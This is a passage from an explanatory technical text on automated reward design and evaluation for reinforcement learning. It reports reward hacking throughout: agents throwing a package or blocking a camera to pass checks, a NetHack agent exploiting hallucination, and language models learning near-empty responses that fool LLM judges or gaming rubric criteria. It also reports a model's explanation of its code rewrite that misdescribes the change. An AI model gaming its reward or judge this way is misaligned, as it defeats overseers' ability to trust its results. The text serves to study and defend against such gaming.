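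When nothing in the reward has an effect, the success rate and average reward both stay near zero. The same happens when the code misreads a variable. Reporting each component's value helps to tell these cases apart, because a weak term varies a little and a broken one usually doesn't vary at all.

### Using the training record to direct the rewrite

Wang and colleagues turned these symptoms into an automatic repair loop:

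1. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
3. A script compares the training record with fixed thresholds and adds a warning for every match.
4. The next prompt contains the old code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings, and a fixed list of common faults. The model writes a new function.

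After at most three rounds, an agent trains from scratch on the final function for 3,000 episodes. All agents learn with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each search takes one to four calls to the language model, and training runs on ordinary processors.

The script has three warnings:

- **Reward hacking:** the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%.
- **Shaping too weak:** the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
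- **Plateau:** the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes.

The plateau warning can't appear in a trial of 500 episodes, so it didn't affect the main results. No warning is specific to misread variables, the most common fault on the grid tasks. Per-step bonuses were more common on the continuous-control tasks.

The table gives average success rates over ten runs on six of the nine grid tasks.

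| Task | No shaping | First draft | After the loop | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The loop helped most where the first drafts were unreliable. In DoorKey-5×5, which agents can learn without shaping, the first drafts lowered performance and the loop only restored it. In FourRooms, every shaped reward did worse than no shaping. On the three tasks left out of the table, the loop did not improve on the first drafts, and two of those tasks stayed below 1% with every reward.

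The KeyCorridor average hides a wide spread. The median run reached 100%, but one run ended at 19% and another at 50%.

Some of the gain there also comes from more training, because the trial runs bring the total to as many as 4,500 episodes. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on the first drafts of the reward code for 4,500 episodes, success on KeyCorridor was 54.8%, which cut the loop's lead from 55 points to 32. The extra training made no difference on DoorKey-8×8.

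A simpler method uses the same budget to write three independent drafts, try each for 500 episodes and keep the best. It reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. The loop's averages are higher, but ten runs are too few to tell the two methods apart statistically.

### What the feedback has to contain

Two control experiments removed parts of the feedback. In one, the model saw only the success rate, the average reward and a request to improve the function. In the other, it also saw the fixed list of common faults, but no warnings about the particular run.

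| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, rewriting the reward code from the numbers alone gave a worse average than the first drafts and about the same average as no reward shaping. A model told only that a reward failed may well change the parts that worked.

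Most of the improvement came with the fixed list, which contains an instruction not to give bonuses at every step, an explanation of the action numbers, and a suggestion to track the agent's position if the shaping is too weak. The warnings may add something, but neither gap is statistically clear. On DoorKey-8×8, 9.9 of the 10 points between the two conditions come from one pair of matching runs, in which the run with the fixed list ended at 1% and the run with warnings reached 100%.

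The worked example in the paper fits this reading. The first draft for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 per step for holding the key while the door was shut. The per-step bonus is just below the break-even value in the example above, so it didn't make waiting the better choice, but it removed most of the incentive to finish quickly. With this draft, the agent succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. The next two versions reached 67% and 78%, and the final one reached 99% after full training. None of the three trial results meets the threshold for any warning, so the model apparently removed the per-step bonus because of the fixed list or its own reading of the code.

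As with Eureka, the explanation that comes with a rewrite doesn't reliably describe what the rewrite does. Wang and colleagues count new code that tracks the agent's progress across the rooms among the key improvements, but in the published program that code only stores the agent's position and never adds anything to the reward. The changes that affect the reward are smaller. The rewrite removes the per-step bonus and a penalty late in the episode, now gives 0.3 for the door, and subtracts 0.05 a step when the agent stands still for more than 60 steps.

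### False alarms

A high average reward with little success can also be a normal stage of learning. The final DoorKey-8×8 program gives up to 0.5 in one-time bonuses. An agent that opens the door in every episode but reaches the goal in only one out of ten has an average reward of about 0.6 and a success rate of 10%. This triggers the reward hacking warning, even though the agent is making good progress and the reward is not flawed.

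In a test with three runs per condition, switching this warning off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The researchers see this as a sign that false alarms had led to needless rewrites. But switching off the plateau warning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could not have appeared in the test, which shows how noisy such small comparisons are.

A better threshold follows from the reward code itself. If the one-time bonuses add up to B, the goal is worth at most 1, and the agent succeeds in a share s of the episodes, the average reward cannot exceed

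B + s

unless some other term is paying out. In the example, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. An average well above it means that the program is paying for something repeatedly, whereas the fixed cutoff of 0.5 cannot distinguish this from early progress.

The false alarms were worse on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no success test, so the script recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. This mismatch triggered a reward hacking warning every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms.

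Wang and colleagues replaced the warnings for these tasks with two based on the trend. The script splits the trial run in half and warns if the average return in the second half is more than 10% lower than in the first, or within 5% of it. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly improved. On HalfCheetah the average return was 2,190 with the first drafts, 2,040 with the old warnings and 2,215 with the new ones, well within the variation between runs. On Hopper the loop reached 472 with the new warnings. The simulator's own reward gave 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, so longer training mattered more on Hopper than a better reward.

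### Meeting the success test by the wrong means

All these checks depend on a trustworthy success rate. If the success test omits a requirement, an agent can pass it in a way the designer didn't want. Reward and success will then both be high, and the checks won't reveal the problem.

In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, Lee and colleagues found that a reward written by Eureka led the humanoid to throw a package it was supposed to push. The task requires the humanoid to walk up to the package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping its hands in contact with it. The success test checks only whether the package is within 10 cm of the target horizontally. Eureka's prompt contained the full instruction, but its search ranked candidate rewards by success and revised them using only numbers, which can look the same for a throw and a push.

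Their own method, Reward Design Agent (RDA), keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and rewriting but has a VLM watch the results. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging during the search:

1. It splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in the case of the package, and writes several reward programs with components for these subtasks.
2. A policy trains on each program, and the system records three videos of each policy.
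3. GPT-5 looks at images from each video and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a description of what the robot did.
4. The program with the highest average score goes into the next round. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then rewrites the code to address the failures it described.

In one round the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. The new code gives each hand a contact score and multiplies the reward for moving the box by the lower one. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward. Averaging the scores would have given it half.

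The repaired reward could still be gamed, because its contact score measures how close each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face, not whether the hand touches the box. A hand hovering 5 cm behind that point scores 0.77. A humanoid could push with its torso while holding its hands near the box, and someone would have to check the videos again to notice.

#### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using GPT-5 and the same training budget for both, and with the benchmarks' hand-written shaped rewards. They used 12 table-top robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, with three runs per task. Alignment measures how well the behaviour in the videos follows the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

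| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Watching the videos made little difference on the short ManiSkill tasks, except for the charger task, which only RDA solved. The gap in alignment was much larger on the four humanoid tasks, but RDA did not improve success there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks.

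The package task shows why a search guided by success rate stops improving. After an early round, RDA's humanoid delivered the package every time, but its alignment was still 0.30. The success rate could no longer distinguish a good push from a bad one, because both scored 1. The scores from the videos still distinguished them, and alignment rose to 0.68 by the end of the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's humanoid.

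An ablation on the charger and package tasks suggests that video analysis was the main cause of the improvement. Adding it to Eureka, along with continued training from the previous round's best policy, raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.82 and success from 0.50 to 0.83. Continued training accounted for only a small part of these gains. Splitting the tasks into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

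Another VLM, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by watching five videos per policy and rating each one four times from 1 to 5. To reduce bias, the researchers chose a different model from the one that guided the search, but both models come from OpenAI and may overlook the same things. RDA's search selected for one VLM's approval, while Eureka's did not, so we would expect RDA to have some advantage when a second VLM does the rating. Human ratings would have shown how much of the gap is real. The description of the scale is also incomplete. Dividing a rating by five, as the paper describes, gives at least 0.2, yet the hand-written reward scores 0.08 on the package task.

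This comparison puts the hand-written rewards at a disadvantage. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the task definitions, and the benchmark's designers could not have written their rewards to match that exact wording. Eureka was given the instruction, so its thrown package is the stronger evidence.

RDA also takes much more computing than the repair loop for grid worlds. One search takes 20 to 40 hours on an A100 graphics processor for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. Its judge, GPT-5, also isn't independent of the code, because the video analysis prompt includes the reward function and its component values and instructs GPT-5 to use them as evidence. A component with a misleading name could therefore influence the judgement meant to expose it.

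### Why a wide search finds the gaps

A single reward program would lead to throwing only by bad luck, but a search over many programs makes throwing likely because it keeps the highest-scoring candidate, regardless of why it scored well.

Suppose that 1% of the programs a model writes lead the humanoid to throw the package, and that throwing scores slightly higher on the fitness function than pushing, perhaps because it is more reliable. Among n independent programs, the chance that at least one leads to throwing is

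1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each program independently has a 1% chance of being a throwing program, the chance of getting at least one is 15% in a batch of 16, 55% in the 80 programs of one Eureka search, and 98% in the 400 programs of its full budget. The search selects such a program whenever one is present. In practice, only the first drafts are independent, which can make the problem worse because if a throwing program wins an early round, every program in the next round is a revision of it.

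Widening the search can find better rewards for the intended behaviour, but it also increases the risk of finding rewards that exploit gaps in the fitness function. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much of the intended behaviour the fitness function covers. The rotation count in Text2Touch had a mild gap of this kind because it favoured speed over a secure grip.

Retraining with new random seeds corrects for a reward that won by luck, but it doesn't help with this kind of gap in the success test, because a reward that leads to throwing will tend to pass the test with every seed. Detecting the gap requires a second measure that wasn't used in the selection. Ranking the candidates with a VLM, as RDA does, replaces the gaps in the success test with those in the VLM's judgement.

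Users of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluation function selects among them, also report solutions that exploit the evaluation function. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, one user described a solution that had defined its own type of list, with a new meaning of "length". Before each search, a second model checks the user's evaluation function for loopholes that AlphaEvolve's developers have seen before. This check caught many common loopholes, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the search. The study gives no rate for these exploits, and the searches were for mathematical solutions rather than rewards, but the selection works the same way.

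### Safety instructions in the prompt

If a policy is meant for a physical robot, the simulator itself can create a gap between the score and the behaviour wanted. According to *DrEureka* (2024), which extends Eureka to physical robots, a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on motor force lowers that score. If a reward program without the penalty produces a speed of 2.0 and one with it produces 1.8, a search that selects for speed keeps the first. Over several rounds, this selection favours rewards with no safety terms.

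One repair is to add the penalty by hand after the search, but someone then has to define it and choose its size without knowing how it will interact with the other terms. Suppose walking gives a reward of 1 per step. With an effort penalty of 0.2 per step, the robot still gains by walking, but with a penalty of 2 it gets more reward by standing still. *DrEureka* cites this kind of overcautious behaviour as the main risk of adding safety terms afterwards.

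*DrEureka* includes safety in the prompt from the start, asking the model for reward terms that cover stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the particular task. The model then writes the task and safety terms together, and every training run tests them in combination. The paper's hypothesis is that this leads to a natural balance between them. Lee and colleagues credit the method with making rewards harder to game.

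The instruction changes which programs the model writes, but the search still ranks them by the fitness function, as Eureka does. If that function measures only speed, a program with a penalty too small to matter will tend to beat one with an effective penalty. A limit that the robot must not exceed, such as a maximum motor force, therefore also belongs in the fitness function, which can give a policy that breaks the limit a score of zero however fast the robot runs.

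## How a model's scores and comparisons are gamed

When a language model or VLM scores behaviour wrongly, there is no faulty line to correct, as there would be in reward code. Its mistakes may also be so rare in a test that they look harmless. Training can make them common, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, including failures that the model scores as successes.

### Why an accurate scorer can mostly reward failures

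Suppose a VLM watches a robot try to open a drawer and outputs yes or no for each episode. It approves 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it is right 92.5% of the time, and only one approval in 19 is wrong.

Early in training, successes are much rarer than in such a test set. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 episodes contain 50 successes and 950 failures. On average the scorer approves 45 of the successes and 47.5 of the failures, so just over half of the rewards go to failures. At a success rate of 1%, it approves 9 successes and 49.5 failures, so about 85% of the rewards go to failures, even though the scorer is still right in about 95% of episodes.

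The agent can still learn if the false approvals are random, because a success earns more reward on average than a failure (0.9 against 0.05).

False approvals with a common cause are far more dangerous. Suppose the scorer approves every episode in which the robot's arm hides the drawer from the camera, and 5% of early failures are like this. At a success rate of 1%, the agent hides the drawer about five times as often as it opens it. Hiding the drawer always earns 1, while opening it earns 0.9 on average, so the best policy under this reward is to block the camera. Once the agent learns to do this, the scorer is wrong in every episode, even though the scorer has not changed.

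A test on episodes collected beforehand can easily miss this. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training. For instance, models that grade each step of a solution are often good at picking the best of several finished answers, but agents may game them severely when these models supply the reward.

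### Image similarity without progress

In *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm's reward depended partly on the similarity between the camera image and a sentence describing the task, computed with LIV, the CLIP-like model that PrefVLM also used. When the task was to open a door, the arm learned something close to blocking the camera. It moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. Even during an expert's successful episode, the similarity did not rise steadily with progress.

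Fu and colleagues tested ten robot-arm tasks that also had a reliable sparse reward of 1 for success. The table gives success rates after training, averaged over five runs.

| Reward and training method | Ten tasks | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37% | 50% |
| With LIV similarity added | 28% | 0% |
| With LIV similarity and a second agent | 54% | 80% |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70% | 100% |
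| FuRL | 76% | 100% |

Adding the similarity reward made the average worse, even though its weight was only 0.05. With CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38%, so a similarity reward doesn't always make the average worse.

FuRL corrects the scorer with fresh labels on the current policy's own episodes. The labels come from the success reward, and they train two small networks that adjust LIV's image and text vectors. For an image from a successful episode with similarity a and one from a failed episode with similarity b, the loss is

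max(0, b − a + δ)

where δ is a margin. If the gripper beside a shut door scores 0.35, an image from a success scores 0.30, and δ is 0.1, the loss is 0.15. Training lowers the first score relative to the second until the success leads by 0.1. The same loss ranks later images of a successful episode above earlier ones.

This correction needs at least one success, and an agent stuck beside the door never produces one. FuRL therefore adds a second agent, trained only on the success reward, and the two agents take turns controlling the robot within each episode. Taking turns raised the average from 28% to 54% without correcting the scorer. The fresh labels then raised it to 70%, and using a picture of the goal to rank failed attempts before the first success added another 6 points. No method solved the two hardest tasks, peg insertion and pick-and-place.

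FuRL takes its labels from the benchmark's success test, so no one has to label episodes by hand. A designer who uses a VLM because no such test exists would need people to label some of the current policy's episodes.

### False approvals and missed successes

Scorers also miss real successes, but Huang, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) that false approvals do more damage. Suppose the drawer scorer approved only half of the successes and none of the failures. Every reward would go to a success, so the agent would learn slowly but in the right direction. A false approval rewards a failure, so the agent learns behaviour it later has to unlearn.

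Missed successes can also do harm if they all fall in one category. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a model learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states because the judge rejected correct answers to them.

Huang and colleagues support their claim with a theoretical upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is tighter if the added reward never overstates how close the agent is to its goal, a condition that one overestimate can break. A looser limit does not necessarily mean a worse policy, so the experiments matter more.

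An experiment compared missed successes with false approvals, starting from a reward that recognized every subgoal correctly. One version left out the reward for some subgoals, and another added a one-time reward of 0.1 at a share of the other locations on the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more. But the same percentage covers many more locations than subgoals, so this doesn't show that a single false approval does more harm than a single missed success.

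#### What the similarity scores overlook

Huang and colleagues also trained agents with actual VLM rewards in three environments where success is rare: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a MiniGrid task with a sequence of instructions, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. An expert had divided each task into instructions, and the reward measured how closely the agent's behaviour matched the current instruction. The researchers had fine-tuned the scoring models on expert play from the same games.

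The models still gave high scores to behaviour that plainly did not follow the instructions. Scores stayed high when the researchers reversed a recording, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped two steps or removed one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards for falling off cliffs.

#### A threshold and a one-time reward

Their correction, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity reward with a single payment for each instruction. From recordings that are known to follow their instructions, it picks a threshold that a chosen share of them reach, say 90%. The agent is paid only when its similarity passes the threshold. The amount is

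reward = max(1 − f, 0)

where f is the share of steps in the previous policy's episodes at which the similarity to that instruction passed the threshold. If the VLM sees "climb the ladder" at 60% of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, the payment is 0.4. For an instruction that it sees at 2% of steps, the payment is 0.98.

A stricter threshold reduces false approvals but also loses some true ones. If it made the drawer scorer approve 50% of successes and 0.5% of failures, the share of rewards going to failures at a 1% success rate would fall from 85% to 50%. BiMI cannot guarantee such an improvement because it sets the threshold using only real successes. This limits how many successes it misses, but the number of false approvals depends on how highly the VLM scores the failures that the agent discovers.

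The table shows scores for one of the two VLM rewards that Huang and colleagues tested. The novelty bonus is DEIR, a separate reward that doesn't use a VLM and is given for seeing new things.

| Added reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM with threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
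| VLM with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected VLM reward did worse than no added reward in all three environments. BiMI tripled the uncorrected reward's score in MiniGrid and raised it slightly in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it in Crafter.

Combining BiMI with the novelty bonus clearly beat the novelty bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score was 53% higher, though Huang and colleagues emphasize how well the two work together. The combination did about as well as the bonus alone in MiniGrid and much worse in Crafter, where an agent with no added reward also beat it. BiMI makes a noisy scorer less harmful, but there was little reason to use the scorer at all in MiniGrid or Crafter.

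### Comparisons in NetHack: Motif

Comparing two outcomes avoids the error that arises when a model's scale shifts from one score to the next. RL-VLM-F trained good policies from comparisons that were right more often than wrong. But comparisons cannot correct a model that consistently prefers the wrong outcome, and they don't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in another part of the reward. An agent found such a flaw in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which uses comparisons to train agents for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game.

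Between 10% and 20% of NetHack's screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." Motif turns these messages into a reward:

1. Agents trained on the game score play NetHack, and a program stores what appears on their screens.
2. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compares pairs of messages. It describes what it knows about NetHack, analyses both messages, and picks the better one or neither.
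3. A reward model learns from 500,000 labelled pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A "neither" label pushes the two rewards towards equality.
4. A new agent trains on the reward model's output, either alone or added to a reward from the game.

The reward model stays fixed while the new agent trains. RL-VLM-F, in contrast, keeps drawing new image pairs from the agent's experience, so a new trick may appear among those the VLM compares.

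Motif has two safeguards against noisy labels. It sets the reward to 0 for the lower-rated half of the messages, and it divides the remaining rewards by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 at first is worth 0.125 the second time and 0.04 the third. The total stays below 1.21 however often the message appears, so the agent soon gains almost nothing by opening and closing the same door. Without this division, agents got caught in endless loops, pursuing items such as armour that they had no actions to use. The exact threshold for setting rewards to 0 had little effect on results.

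#### Scores and steering

The agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards worked better still, and in some cases Motif doubled the score of the agents that had produced the original messages. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to Motif rewarding events that usually lead to progress, such as finding a hidden passage, long before the agent earns any points.

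In one respect, Motif's reward was closer to what people want than the official score was. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Motif's reward, though that figure varied widely between runs.

Changing the prompt also changed the behaviour in the expected direction. Compared with a prompt that gave no information about the game, asking for gold produced 106% more gold, and asking for combat produced 150% more kills. Asking the agent to go down the dungeon increased its descents by only 17%.

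#### The hallucinated oracle

In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

Yet the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The success test checked only what appeared next to the agent, so it counted this as finding the oracle.

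Agents trained only on the task reward did not discover the trick. The loophole was in the environment's success test, but exploiting it took survival skills that the agent learned from Motif's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but unwanted behaviour when combined.

A small change to the prompt removed the behaviour. In the new version, the model was told to summarise each message instead of analysing it and to comment on its uncertainty, and the word "message" replaced "description". The agent trained on the resulting labels went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference to the game score. These effects would be hard to predict from the two prompts, so a designer who rewords a prompt has to inspect the trained agent again.

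Rewording a prompt is a poor defence because its effect is unpredictable. Klissarov and colleagues also fixed the success test so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif could still solve this version, but less often.

### Judges that approve empty answers

When the agent is a language model, it can try any text on its judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious weakness in their judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the trained model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a generic opening with no solution, but the judge kept approving them.

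The researchers then tested ten such empty responses, some just a punctuation mark, on five sets of mathematical and general questions, where every approval was an error. The table shows these errors alongside the judges' agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False approvals, average | False approvals, worst case |
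|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B approved empty answers more than four times as often. Ordinary answers are almost never empty, so measuring agreement on them does little to reveal this weakness. Two other commercial models, o1 and Claude 4, approved empty answers 6.0% and 12.4% of the time on average. Larger judges were not necessarily safer. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to empty answers.

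#### Retraining the judge

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own judge. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to the 160,000 in the original set and trained Qwen2.5-7B on all of them. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples.

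The retrained judge approved almost no empty answers and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 training examples. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained only on those examples, had already reduced the average approval rate for empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%. The new examples mainly helped with the worst cases.

These rates come from a fixed list of responses, all of the same general kind. A model in training keeps producing new responses, so a designer would need to collect the ones the judge wrongly approves and retrain the judge again.

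#### Changing the prompt or taking a vote

A simpler fix is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge compares only the response with the reference answer. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false approval rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where judges often need the question to understand the answer.

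Asking the same judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so it can't separate their effects. Voting alone can raise the rate. If a judge approves a particular empty answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts approves it 84% of the time.

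### Gaming a rubric

Rubrics give the judge narrower questions, but a model can still learn which criteria the judge credits too easily. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

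At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

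Before training, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements on medical answers were false approvals. The shares in the table are much higher, but as in the drawer example, they count errors only among new approvals. Chance variation in the judge's output also produces some new approvals, which adds to the shares even if the model has learned nothing. The rise in the shares during training is therefore better evidence of gaming than their level. The rise was about the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

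An outside test confirmed that the answers got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end. A stronger judge is the best-supported defence here, although it costs much more to run and still credited many criteria that the panel rejected.

Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but the weak judge's reward kept rising, so it did not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. *Reproducing, Analyzing,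 and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes such methods easier to test by planting known biases in a judge, so that researchers can identify when a model starts to exploit them.

#### How the judge and the rubric fail

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met into three groups. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming a drug but not the dose. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was about the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the errors of both were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

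Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones would address the first group, but easy criteria could then make up for a missed critical one, as they did for the dangerous sodium bicarbonate answer. As an alternative, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that they count only if an answer meets all of them. If the correct calculation and the safe dose counted only together, the sodium bicarbonate answer would earn 0.7 / 5.3, or 0.13, instead of 0.32.

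*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimizing against the same list. This makes it harder for the model to rely on a few easy criteria, but it should help less against a judge that is too lenient on all of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training.

Even a perfect judge cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric leaves out. When the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria reward an answer for including a particular point, so a model can raise its score by adding more claims, including false ones that no criterion mentions.

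### Using several scorers

*RubricArmor* lists ensembles, which combine several reward models, among the common defences against gaming. In the drawer example, suppose three scorers each approve 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and the agent gets a reward only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, all three approve 73% of successes and 0.0125% of failures. At a success rate of 1%, the share of rewards that go to failures falls from 85% with one scorer to about 1.7% with three.

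If all three judges approve the same failures, requiring them to agree doesn't catch those failures and still rejects more successes than a single judge would. The evidence suggests that judges share many weaknesses. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models from several companies approved the same empty answers, although at very different rates, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kinds of error in their weak and strong judges. Before relying on an ensemble, a designer should therefore check how often its members approve the same failures, using episodes from the policy currently in training.

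## Checking a generated reward with a few trusted labels

Suppose a designer has a generated reward and an expert who can judge 50 episodes. Each judgement is a trusted label, meaning it is treated as correct. If the designer saves some of the labels for episodes from the trained policy, 50 are enough to catch many bad rewards, though not to prove that a reward is safe to train on.

### Six checks in order

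The checks that need no labels or only a few come first:

1. Run the reward on stored episodes whose quality is already known. These might be a complete success, the same recording cut off halfway, a robot that stands still, random actions, and any trick that agents have used before, such as hiding the drawer from the camera. The success should get the highest return.
2. Have the expert grade 15 varied episodes, and see whether the reward puts them in the same order.
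3. Train briefly with two or three random seeds, and look for warning signs such as a high average reward with little success.
4. Watch five of the highest-scoring episodes with the expert.
5. Have the expert label 25 new episodes from the trained policy.
6. Decide whether to train in full, repair the reward or discard it.

This uses 45 labels. The other five can be used as examples in a scorer's prompt, or in the fifth check if the reward is code.

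Watching episodes matters because a success test can miss problems a person would see at once. The humanoid that Lee and colleagues trained with a Eureka reward passed its test by throwing the package. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than Eureka, gives an idea of how much a few comments can add. In its system, GPT-4o writes reward code for a racing game, an agent trains on each of five programs, and GPT-4.1 picks the best agent. One of the researchers then commented on that agent, and the comment went into the next prompt.

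With human comments and four rounds per run, all ten runs produced an agent that stayed within set limits for collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments, three of ten runs did. With human comments but a single program per round, eight did, so human comments seem to have mattered more than generating several programs per round.

The decision to use the reward depends more on the pattern of its errors than on their number. Two false approvals with unrelated causes may be tolerable, but two approvals of the same trick are a reason to stop. After repairing the reward, the designer needs new episodes and labels, because the old ones mainly show whether the known fault is gone.

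### Error rates and their uncertainty

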